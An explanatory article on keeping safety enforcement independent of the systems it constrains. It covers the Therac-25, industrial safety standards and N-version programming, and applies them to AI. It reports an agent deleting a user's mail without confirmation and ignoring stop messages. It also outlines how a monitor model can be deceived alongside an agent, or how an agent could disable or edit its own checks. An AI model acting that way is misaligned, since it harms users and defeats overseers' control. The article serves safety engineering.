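# Independent Enforcement of Safety Limits on AI Systems

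## What independent enforcement means

Independent enforcement of a safety limit means keeping the equipment that enforces the limit separate from the equipment that runs the machine, so that a fault in the control equipment doesn't disable the safety equipment. Chemical plants, reactors and many factory machines have some form of it. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, is the best-known example of a product whose designers removed much of it. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result.

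### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, the machine used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays, it used a current about a hundred times greater, because the beam had to strike a target and then pass through a filter that absorbed much of the output. A turntable held the magnets, target and filter, and rotated the right ones into the beam's path. If the turntable's position did not match the beam, the patient could receive a concentrated beam with nothing to spread or weaken it.

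The earlier Therac-20 guarded against this in hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes its independent circuits, which monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and its mechanical interlocks, devices that keep a machine from operating until a required condition holds. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and instead relied on the software that ran the machine for much of this protection.

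In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, changed it to "e" for electron and moved quickly through the rest of the form. One part of the program registered the change and positioned the turntable for electrons. Another part had already finished reading the form and left the beam at its X-ray settings. The prescribed dose was 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations indicated that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. The console showed an underdose and a low-priority pause, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. The patient died five months later. A second patient at the same clinic was overdosed because of the same error in April and died within three weeks.

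The Therac-20 contained the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that whenever a new class of students started using the Therac-20 there, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. He traced this to the editing sequences that had caused the Tyler overdoses. Leveson and Turner explain that the Therac-20's independent protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. On the Therac-25, which lacked such circuits, the same error led to two deaths.

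The evidence for the other four accidents is more uneven. In the second accident at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, the beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for aligning the patient, which put a mirror where the target should have been. A working hardware check on turntable position would have prevented this. Leveson and Turner could not determine which software errors caused the remaining three accidents. The claim that interlocks would have prevented all six is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because a circuit that cuts the beam after one excessive pulse works regardless of what made the pulse excessive. AECL added such a circuit in 1987.

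The missing hardware was one of several problems. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure. Malfunction messages were so common that operators had stopped worrying about them. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. On the day of the first Tyler accident, the operator had no working video or audio link to the treatment room. AECL told both Yakima and Tyler that the machine could not have caused an overdose.

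Hardware interlocks also break. In February 2001 an accelerator in Białystok, Poland, injured five patients although it had one. *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok*, an expert mission report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes how staff restarted the machine after a power cut and resumed treatment with a faulty dose monitor and a damaged interlock component. The IAEA's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction* explains that a failed fuse in the monitor's power supply led to a high dose rate while the display showed a low one, and that a diode had broken in the interlock chain that should have flagged the problem.

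Another reason not to generalise too quickly from the Therac-25 is that its accidents involved coding errors, which is unusual. Three decades later, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements, where the program met its specification but the specification was wrong. An interlock can only enforce a limit that somebody specified, so moving the check into separate hardware does not help if nobody foresaw the danger.

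### The parts of an enforcement path

An enforcement path is everything needed to make a limit hold. Lundteigen's lecture notes *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Norwegian University of Science and Technology, 2026) divide the industrial version into three parts: a sensor that detects the condition, decision logic that determines whether it calls for a response, and an actuator that carries out the response. On a pressurised tank, a transmitter measures the pressure, a small controller compares the reading with a fixed threshold, and a valve shuts off the flow when the reading exceeds it. All three have to work, because even a perfect controller can't stop the flow if the valve is jammed. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the whole path is independent than whether "the checker" is.

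The response has to bring the equipment to a safe state, which is a hazard-free condition that the equipment can reach and hold. Often this means stopping. For the Therac-25, it meant turning the beam off. But Lundteigen lists cases where stopping is unsafe: an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches an airport, a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water moving, and some chemical plants have to run until a reaction is complete. Some equipment has no single state that is safe in every situation, so designers choose the state that suits the most critical mode of operation.

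Engineers try to build the parts of the enforcement path so that foreseeable faults, such as a loss of power or of a sensor signal, put them into the safe state. For example, a spring can close a shutdown valve when the power holding it open is lost. A check that permits or blocks actions is said to fail closed if it blocks the action when it is broken, cannot be reached or produces no decision. (The phrase comes from gates. For valves, the safe position may be open, as it usually is for cooling water.) Failing closed causes unnecessary stops, which give operators who tire of them a motive to bypass the check.

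The Therac-25 software treated the absence of a fault as permission to turn on the beam, as the Yakima accident of 1987 showed. While the machine waited for set-up to finish, the program ran a routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. Another part of the program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold nothing higher than 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed the "set" button at exactly such a moment, so the software skipped the check, recorded no fault, and turned on the beam. If the design had required a positive signal that the turntable was in place, a skipped check would have kept the beam off.

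An enforcement path is structurally independent to the extent that no fault, action or compromise of the constrained system can stop the path from working. Independence comes in degrees. Lundteigen gives the example of two shutdown systems on one plant that share a main valve, each with its own smaller valve to trigger it. The systems are independent only up to the shared valve. In railway signalling and much machinery, control and safety cannot be fully separated, because a failure of normal operation may itself be the loss of safety. Engineers in these fields therefore build the whole control system to the standard of a safety system.

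The words "action" and "compromise" matter less in a traditional plant, because an ordinary pressure controller can fail but does not log in to the shutdown system and change the threshold. Some AI systems have the means to make changes like that.

### What the limit has to constrain

Three kinds of constrained system recur in the literature on AI: learned controllers, language models, and AI agents that call tools. A learned controller is a program that turns sensor readings into commands, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle. Its behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, not from rules that an engineer wrote down. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and write programs. It receives its instructions as text, in the same stream as the material it works on. A language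 model alone can only produce text, but an AI agent that calls tools connects the model to software that carries out the commands in its output, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file, and returns the results to the model as more text.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw running on a computer at home, with the instruction to ask for confirmation before acting. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On the real inbox, the agent began deleting mail without asking. A screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows Yue repeatedly messaging the agent to stop while the deletions continued, and Yue eventually had to run to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was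 so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text to make room for new text, and that the instruction was lost in the process. Yue had not fully worked out the cause, but on this account the limit was only a sentence in the agent's working text and stopped applying when compaction removed it.

### Five degrees of separation

Designers can make a limit more independent of the system than that. The table orders the options by how much the system and its limit share, and lists for each option a single failure that would defeat both.

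| Degree | Where the limit sits | A single failure that defeats both system and limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the model's training, or in its prompt | The model loses or misreads the instruction, and nothing else holds the limit |
| 2 | In a second model that reads the same text | One deceptive email leads the agent into a harmful action and leads the second model to rate the action harmless |
| 3 | In a fixed program outside the model, on the same machine | An intruder, or the agent itself, gains administrator rights on the machine and switches the program off |
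| 4 | In a program in a hardware-isolated compartment of the machine, or on another computer | A sensor that feeds both the model and the program sticks at a normal reading |
| 5 | In a path with its own sensor, logic and actuator | The hazard analysis behind both designs overlooks a danger, so neither responds to it |

Yue's instruction and the messages from the phone both belong at degree 1, since they reached the agent as more text for the same model. At degree 2, the second model may come from a different company and have different training, which makes a shared mistake less likely but still possible. The Therac-25's turntable check belongs at degree 3. It was a fixed program with no learning, but it ran on the same computer as the treatment software and depended on variables that software wrote. The hardware-isolated compartment at degree 4 is a region of a chip whose memory the rest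 of the machine cannot alter, so even an administrator of the main system cannot edit the check.

A limit at degree 1 or 2 is a learned guardrail, because it depends on a model's judgement. A rule check is a fixed program that allows or blocks actions according to explicit rules, regardless of where the program runs.

The degrees rank limits by how separate their enforcement is, not by overall merit. A degree 5 limit has to concern something that a sensor can measure and an actuator can stop, such as pressure, speed or radiation dose. No instrument measures whether an email's owner would miss it, so limits of that kind may have to be enforced at a lower degree. A high degree also doesn't mean that the enforcement is well maintained, since a separate interlock still counts as separate when one of its diodes is broken.

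### Independent of what?

People who call a safeguard "independent" may have any of three things in mind, and a safeguard can have one without the others.

A check is independent of the model if it still runs, and can still act, when the constrained system malfunctions or works against it. The first four rows of the table mostly concern this kind of independence.

Independence from the model's inputs is easier to overlook. The Therac-25 measured its dose with ion chambers. The concentrated beam saturated them, so they gave a low reading, and the console at Tyler showed 6 units delivered out of 202. A second computer fed by the same chambers would have registered the same underdose, however well isolated it was. Even a separate instrument may not be enough if it works on the same principle. When Fritz Hager, the Tyler hospital's physicist, reproduced the fault, the first measurement was about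 804 rads. Hager then realised that this ion chamber had saturated too, adjusted the set-up and measured more than 4,000. A check on an AI agent has the same weakness if it relies on the agent's own description of what a command will do.

Enforcement can also be independent of the organisation that builds or runs the system. AECL designed the Therac-25, analysed its safety and investigated its accidents. The Vancouver clinic added its own interlock on the current of the electron gun, which AECL called redundant. J. A. Rawlinson, a physicist at the Ontario Cancer Institute, proposed that a panel independent of the manufacturer analyse each new type of accelerator before its first use. Leveson and Turner quote his proposal at length. An outside body of this kind can insist that somebody fit safety hardware, but it does not supply the sensor or stop the beam itself. In September 1985 a consultant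 to the clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, where the second overdose had occurred, recommended a device to verify the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL for the device that November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January. AECL announced it in February 1987, after four more overdoses.

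## What safety standards require of protection systems

IEC 61508 is the general standard for protection equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical equipment, published the standard's first parts in 1998, more than ten years after the last Therac-25 overdose. The standard covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. This includes a sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor, but not heat-resistant insulation on the same motor, although both protect against the same hazard.

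The standard lets designers either separate the ordinary control system from the safety equipment and claim very little reliability for the control system, or build the control system to the same standard as the safety equipment. It does not require safety functions to run on separate hardware, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Many of the detailed rules for chemical plants, reactors and cars exist to make sure designers take at least one of these two options.

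### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 starts from the individual safety function. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) describes a machine whose rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. When somebody lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, a switch has to cut the motor's power and apply a brake, so that the blade stops within one second. The second half of the specification is how dependably this has to happen, which here is safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2) on a scale from 1 to 4. The level applies to the whole chain of switch, circuit, motor and brake.

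The table gives the failure targets for each level. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) lists the same targets from the standard's 2010 edition.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | One per million to one per 100,000 hours |
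| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | One per 10 million to one per million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | One per 100 million to one per 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | One per billion to one per 100 million hours |

The probability of failure on demand applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year, like most emergency shutdown systems. The hourly rate applies to functions that act more often or continuously.

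To choose a level, designers compare the risk without the function to the risk they can tolerate. Suppose the controls on a tank let the pressure rise too far once every ten years, and the tank would burst each time without protection. If the owner can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years, the protection may fail on at most one demand in 500. That is a probability of 0.002, which falls within SIL 2.

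The 0.002 has to cover more than a failure to respond. A safety function can also respond and turn out to be ineffective, or act at the wrong moment and create a hazard of its own. Fowler expresses the risk reduction that a function really delivers as

δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(l) − δR(c)

where δR(max) is the reduction from a function that never fails, δR(l) is what failures to act take away, and δR(c) is the new risk from spurious or incorrect action. Reliability affects only the last two terms. If the function addresses the wrong danger, δR(max) is small and no SIL will rescue it, which is Leveson's point about flawed requirements in another form. Fowler had earlier found some rail and air-traffic safety standards "wholly inadequate" because they concentrated on reliability and neglected how much risk the function could remove in the first place.

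The term "SIL 3 controller" is imprecise because, according to a note in the standard that Fowler cites, a SIL is not a property of a system or a component. A controller may be good enough to form part of a SIL 3 function, but whether the function reaches SIL 3 also depends on the sensor, the valve and everything else in the enforcement path.

The figures in the table are also less certain for software than they appear. Engineers can estimate how often a relay or a transistor fails from records of other relays and transistors. A programming error has no such rate, because it is in the program from the start and causes a failure whenever a particular input triggers it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, acknowledges that the probability of such systematic failures cannot in general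 be quantified, but it allows designers to claim the target figure if they have met all of the standard's requirements. A SIL 3 claim for a program is therefore mainly a claim about how rigorously people specified, wrote and tested it. The assumption that this rigour yields fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands comes from industrial experience and judgement.

The second edition, published in April 2010 (IEC, 2010), is still in force. The final vote on the first part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

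### Leaving the control system outside the standard

Almost any control system affects safety, because its failures create the situations in which the protection has to act. IEC 61508 nevertheless lets designers treat it as not safety-related. A support page from a maker of industrial controllers, Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To ...* (2025), summarises the conditions, using IEC text from 2005. The designers have to

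- allow for a dangerous failure of the control system more often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years;
- demonstrate that the control system achieves the rate they allowed for;
- determine all of its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes; and
- keep it separate from, and independent of, all safety-related systems.

SIL 1, the lowest grade of dependability, also begins at one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so a control system outside the standard cannot be credited with even that grade.

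Separation isn't sufficient, though it gets most of the attention. Designers choose the level of a shutdown system partly by how often it will have to act. Suppose the owner of the tank replaces its controller with a learned one, which lets the pressure rise too far once a year instead of once every ten years. With the same, equally independent shutdown system, the tank now bursts about once in 500 years instead of once in 5,000. So even with an independent shutdown system, designers still have to find out how a learned controller fails and how often. For a neural network, this may be the hardest of the four conditions to satisfy.

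### Process plants

IEC 61511 applies the general standard to chemicals, oil and gas, paper and similar industries. The current edition is the second, published in 2016 and amended in 2017, which IEC (2026) included in the set of standards it issued in February. The first edition, from 2003, is easier to obtain because India adopted it as a national standard and the text is publicly available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009). Parts of the first edition are out of date. According to its foreword, the second edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), adds a requirement for a security risk assessment and expands the requirements on control systems that serve as protection layers.

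A protection layer is a measure that stands between a disturbance and an accident, such as an alarm with an operator to answer it, a relief valve or an automatic shutdown. Plant owners often want to count part of the ordinary control system as a layer too, such as a routine that closes the feed valve when a tank is nearly full. The standard allows this, but they may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for it. (The first edition put the factor "below 10".) To claim more, they must build the control system to the standard. According to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, one reason to keep the claim low is that part of the control system may also have caused the disturbance.

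SIL 1 begins at a tenfold reduction in risk or, when measured by failure rate, at one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. IEC 61511 also applies the second figure when designers estimate how often a control system outside the standard will place a demand on the protection. They may not assume fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Under both limits, dependability that nobody has demonstrated to the standard counts for less than SIL 1.

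The second edition lets an owner claim the tenfold reduction twice, for two separate routines in the control system, only if something other than the control system started the event, such as a pump failure. If the control system itself started the event, the owner may claim no more than one layer in it. Each layer has to be independent of the other and of whatever started the event, to the extent that the claim depends on that independence. Two such layers could together reduce the risk a hundredfold at most, and only if their failures are independent of each other.

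Many plants have a hot backup controller, a duplicate that runs alongside the main one and takes over if it fails. A note in the second edition rules out using it as the second layer. The two controllers share a backplane (the board that connects their modules), firmware, diagnostics and the mechanism that transfers control between them, and an undetected fault may be present in both. A hot backup is a good defence against a burnt-out circuit board but not against a mistake in the program, because both controllers run the same program. A second copy of an AI model would fail as an independent check on the first for the same reason.

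The standard requires designers to separate the control system from the safety system only if they do not intend to qualify the control system to the standard. In that case, the control system must be separate and independent enough that it cannot undermine the safety system's ability to do its job. The second edition keeps this rule from the first. The two systems may exchange operating data, and they may even share devices if a failure of the control system leaves the safety functions intact.

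Designers are most tempted to share sensors and valves between the control and shutdown systems, because these devices are expensive to install. Suppose a plant uses one valve both to regulate the flow and to shut it off in an emergency. If the valve sticks open, that single fault raises the pressure and also prevents the shutdown system from stopping the flow. The standard forbids sharing a device when one fault could have both effects, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

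Separate devices can still fail together, so IEC 61511 requires designers to assess the independence, diversity and physical separation of the protection layers, and the likelihood that one cause will disable several of them. The first edition gives the example of a process fluid that plugs both the relief valves and the shutdown system's sensors. The assessment may be purely qualitative, so much depends on the assessor's judgement.

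Some smaller rules are also relevant to AI agents. By default, a safety system must have a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that operates the valves without going through the logic controller. Summer Yue had no such means, because the messages she sent from her phone went to the same agent that was deleting the mail. Once the safety system has brought the process to a safe state, it must keep the process there until someone resets it. If a dangerous fault in the safety system raises an alarm that an operator must act on to keep the process safe, that alarm counts as part of the safety system and must be independent of the control system.

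### From air-gapped to common

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group for plant owners, distinguishes four architectures by how separate the control and safety systems are in practice. It focuses on the logic controllers, although the separation requirement also covers sensors, valves and wiring.

| Architecture | What the control and safety systems share |
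|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing. Controllers, networks and engineering workstations are separate, and often come from different suppliers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link between the two controllers |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation. The controllers and their input and output modules stay separate |
| Common | The logic controller itself, and in some designs the same processor |

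In 2017 the association described the air-gapped design as a legacy concept. Integrated systems were becoming more common, but there were still few systems with a common controller. Third parties can certify all four designs to IEC 61508, so a plant can follow the standards without an air gap.

The 61508 Association gives five reasons for separating the two systems:

1. It reduces failures that affect both systems, and limits what a failure of the control system can do to the safety system.
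2. It leaves engineers free to change, maintain and test the control system.
3. It makes the safety system easier to validate and assess.
4. It helps to secure the safety system against unauthorised access.
5. It reduces the analysis that engineers need to show that they have designed and managed both systems properly.

Much of this list concerns the work needed to show that a system is safe. Plants change their control systems far more often than their safety systems. If both run on one processor, someone has to check whether each change to the control program has disturbed the safety program. With two controllers, the answer is usually obvious. The same applies to AI systems, whose developers replace models every few months. A check that shares nothing with the model doesn't need to have its own workings reassessed each time, although the limit it enforces may need reassessment.

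Two air-gapped systems from different suppliers had different design teams and components, which gave some assurance against shared mistakes without anyone having to plan for it. As designs become more integrated, a single supplier may make both systems. It then has to build in the differences deliberately, and a certifier has to check them. The same engineers may also now design, modify and maintain both systems. The association recommends separate teams where possible, with separate documents and test procedures. Cybersecurity risk also rises with integration.

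### Reactors

Nuclear standards leave designers less room to argue that sharing is acceptable. The main American standard is IEEE 603, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and federal regulations incorporate its 1991 edition. It requires safety systems to perform their functions despite any single failure, which in practice means redundant channels. The channels must be independent of one another and of the effects of the accident they respond to. They must also be independent of the plant's other systems, so that no credible failure in a control system can prevent the safety system from doing its job. Once a protective action begins, it must run to completion, and only a deliberate operator action may return the equipment to normal.

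IEEE 603 differs from process-plant standards on cases like the stuck valve, where one event both creates the danger and disables the response. For a chemical plant, an analysis that finds the overall risk acceptable is enough. When such an event occurs in the sensors and logic, IEEE 603 requires additional protection, provided by channels or equipment that the same event cannot disable.

A companion standard, IEEE 384, covers physical independence through distance, barriers and electrical isolation. Cables for redundant channels run in separate trays or behind barriers so that one fire does not burn through all of them. When a safety channel sends a reading to the control room's ordinary computers, the signal passes through an isolation device such as an optical coupler, which carries the data as light. A short circuit or voltage surge on the ordinary side then cannot travel back into the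 safety channel.

None of this stops a programming error that is present in every channel. Nuclear regulators from several countries, including Britain, Sweden and Finland, address this problem in a common position, *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors*. They permit software in protection systems but treat with extreme caution any claim that a single software-based system will fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands, which is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. IEC 61508 permits a SIL 4 claim in principle. The first edition of IEC 61511 instructed designers to avoid relying on a single SIL 4 function where reasonably practicable and to consider a safer process or more layers instead, because such performance is so hard to achieve and maintain. The regulators' caution seems right for software in particular, because estimates of its failure probability rest so little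 on measurement.

IEC 61513, the international standard for this equipment, sets requirements for a plant's overall instrumentation and control architecture and for each system within it. IEC (2026) is the newly reissued version.

### Cars

A car has no room for separate trays of cables, and carmakers want to run many functions on a few shared computers. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, therefore places more emphasis on separation inside a computer. It grades requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the driver could control it. Below ASIL A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

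Software of different grades may share a processor if there is freedom from interference, which the standard defines as the absence of cascading failures, in which a fault in one element causes a failure in another. A bug in the music player must not overwrite the braking software's memory, use up its processing time or corrupt its messages. Typical defences are memory protection in the processor, timers that detect a stalled program and checks on each message. If developers cannot establish freedom from interference, they have to bring all the software on the processor up to the highest grade that any of it requires.

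Freedom from interference is a weaker requirement than independence. Two programs that cannot disturb each other may still stop at the same moment because they share a power supply. Under ISO 26262, elements are independent only if they are free of cascading failures and of common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables both.

Manufacturers need the stronger property if they want to split a strict requirement between two elements, which is known as ASIL decomposition. They can meet an ASIL D requirement with two independent elements developed to ASIL B, with one at C and one at A, or with one at D and one at QM. The last option suits a complicated function with a simple monitor, because the monitor is developed to ASIL D and the function needs only ordinary quality management for that requirement. This resembles the arrangement in IEC 61508, where the control system stays outside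 the standard because something independent meets the safety requirements instead. As in process plants, running the same software twice does not by itself justify a lower grade, and the manufacturer has to analyse what could make both elements fail together. The targets for random hardware failures still apply to the requirement as a whole after the split.

### Software, and functions that cannot be separated

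These standards allow software to carry out safety functions. One of the seven parts of IEC 61508 is entirely about software, and the 2004 guide counts any system that carries out safety functions as safety-related, whatever its technology. Its examples include emergency shutdown systems, railway signalling, and a system that interlocks and controls the dose of a radiotherapy machine. The Therac-25's turntable check could have been a legitimate safety function in software, but its designers would have needed a hazard analysis that accounted for programming errors. They would also have had to make the check independent of the treatment program, or develop that whole program to the level required for the check.

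Moving a function into hardware isn't enough to meet the standards. A separate relay with no hazard analysis and no record of tests has no safety integrity level (SIL). The standards may exempt a simple device from some requirements if engineers know how each component can fail and can work out completely how the device behaves when one does, as with a limit switch that cuts power to a motor. Hardware interlocks often qualify and large programs don't, which may be part of why people think the standards require hardware.

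Some safety functions cannot be taken out of the control system, and assuming that they all can is the other misunderstanding. Lundteigen's examples of railway signalling and machinery are such cases. When a signalling system shows green for a track that is already occupied, there is no earlier disturbance for a second system to detect, so the relevant targets are the hourly failure rates in the SIL table. The same applies to fly-by-wire aircraft controls and the systems that hold a ship in position beside an oil platform, both on the IEC guide's list.

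In these cases, the designers have to build the combined system to the safety standard. Under IEC 61511, all hardware and software that could harm a safety function, in normal operation or after a fault, counts as part of the safety system and has to meet the highest SIL involved. This requirement is severe for a system that contains a neural network. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 covers only some classes of AI software, and one of those classes must also meet additional requirements from another document.

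Designers need not treat the rest of the software as part of the safety system if they show that the two are adequately independent. A note in the first edition of IEC 61511 defines this to mean that neither a failure of the non-safety functions nor "programming access" to the non-safety software can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. The note presumably covers an engineer who edits the control program and breaks the safety program by mistake. A coding agent that can edit its own checker's files has the same access, so the checker fails this test even if its rules are perfect.

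## How much risk a second, independent path removes

A protected machine has an accident when the process puts a demand on the protection and the protection fails to respond. The accident rate is therefore a product:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

If two protections fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their individual chances of failure, so adding even a modest second device can greatly reduce risk. But separately written programs generally don't fail independently, and neither do AI models from different companies. The actual reduction in risk can then be smaller by a factor of ten or more.

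### Two shutdown systems on one tank

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises too far once every two years, or 0.5 times a year, and the shutdown system fails on 1% of these occasions, which puts the system on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The tank then bursts 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year, or once every 200 years.

The owner adds a second shutdown system that also fails on 1% of demands. If the failures are independent, both systems fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands. The tank then bursts 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 times a year, or once in 20,000 years.

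Now suppose that 10% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a technician who miscalibrates both pressure sensors on the same afternoon. The beta-factor model splits failures in this way, and beta is the fraction with a common cause. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508. With a beta of 10%, the calculation goes as follows:

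1. Common-cause failures occur on 10% of 0.01, or 0.001 of demands. Neither system works on these.
2. Each system's other failures occur on 0.009 of demands. They are independent, so they coincide on 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of demands.
3. Both systems therefore fail on about 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081 of demands.
4. The tank bursts 0.5 × 0.001081 = 0.00054 times a year. That is 5.4 in 10,000 a year, roughly eleven times the rate with full independence.

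The second system is still worth having, but it reduces the risk about ninefold instead of a hundredfold. The table adds two further cases.

| Protection | Fails on demand | Tank bursts once in |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 0.01 | 200 years |
| Two systems, beta 10% | 0.00108 | 1,850 years |
| Three systems, beta 10% | 0.00100 | 2,000 years |
| Two systems, beta 1% | 0.00020 | 10,100 years |
| Two systems, fully independent | 0.0001 | 20,000 years |

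With a beta of 10%, more than nine in ten of the remaining accidents come from the common cause. Adding a third system that shares the weakness barely helps, but reducing beta to 1% cuts the accident rate by more than a factor of five. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, suggests building the two channels around different physical measurements, technologies, signal paths, ways of acting or power sources.

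The model does not predict beta, so the analyst has to supply a value. The natural first guess was that beta would be close to zero for programs written by different people.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Several teams write a program to the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. If the assumption holds, a wrong majority should be extremely rare.

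In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

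In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

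Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the program's limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and other programmers handled only one of these cases. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so the teaching at one of them can't explain the faults.

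Knight and Leveson tested one small program. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures implies, not that it fails. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's originators, conjectured that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. That may be right, but showing it would take another experiment.

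### Why hard inputs defeat separate programs

Programs developed independently can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) summarises the theory, which dates from the 1980s.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and a typical program fails on half of the hard inputs and none of the others. It then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Multiplying the failure rates of two such programs gives a predicted joint failure rate of 0.005 × 0.005, or 25 in a million inputs. But both programs face the same hard inputs, and the chance that both fail on any one of these is 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter. They therefore fail together on a quarter of 1% of all inputs, or 2,500 in a million, which is a hundred times the predicted rate.

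Here the failures are independent on any given input. The dependence appears only when one averages over inputs, because a failure of the first program is evidence that the input was a hard one. In general,

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

where pA and pB are the two programs' failure probabilities, and θA and θB are the chances of failure on a particular input. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. It could in theory be negative, in which case two programs would do better than independence predicts, but nobody has a good way to show this for a particular system.

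Measuring the covariance is about as hard as testing the combined system directly, which would take too many tests to be feasible if failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment using AI coding agents, which make it easy to produce many versions of a program. Five agent systems, running 23 models in total, wrote programs in three languages from the original specification. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a predicted 115. Most of the faults were in two of the fifteen launch conditions, where many programs computed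 the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million for a single program to 131 in a million across every possible trio. If the programs had failed independently, the average for trios would have been below one in a million, given their individual failure rates.

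### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities is legitimate. They started with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so the requirement allowed it to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, and it is simple enough that it might contain no design faults.

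Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is "perfect" if it will never fail to meet the critical safety requirement, however long it runs. (The analysis sets aside worn-out components, which engineers understand better.) Let pA be the chance that a demand picked at random defeats A, and pB the chance that B is imperfect. Then:

P(system fails) = P(A fails and B fails)

≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

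= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= pA × pB

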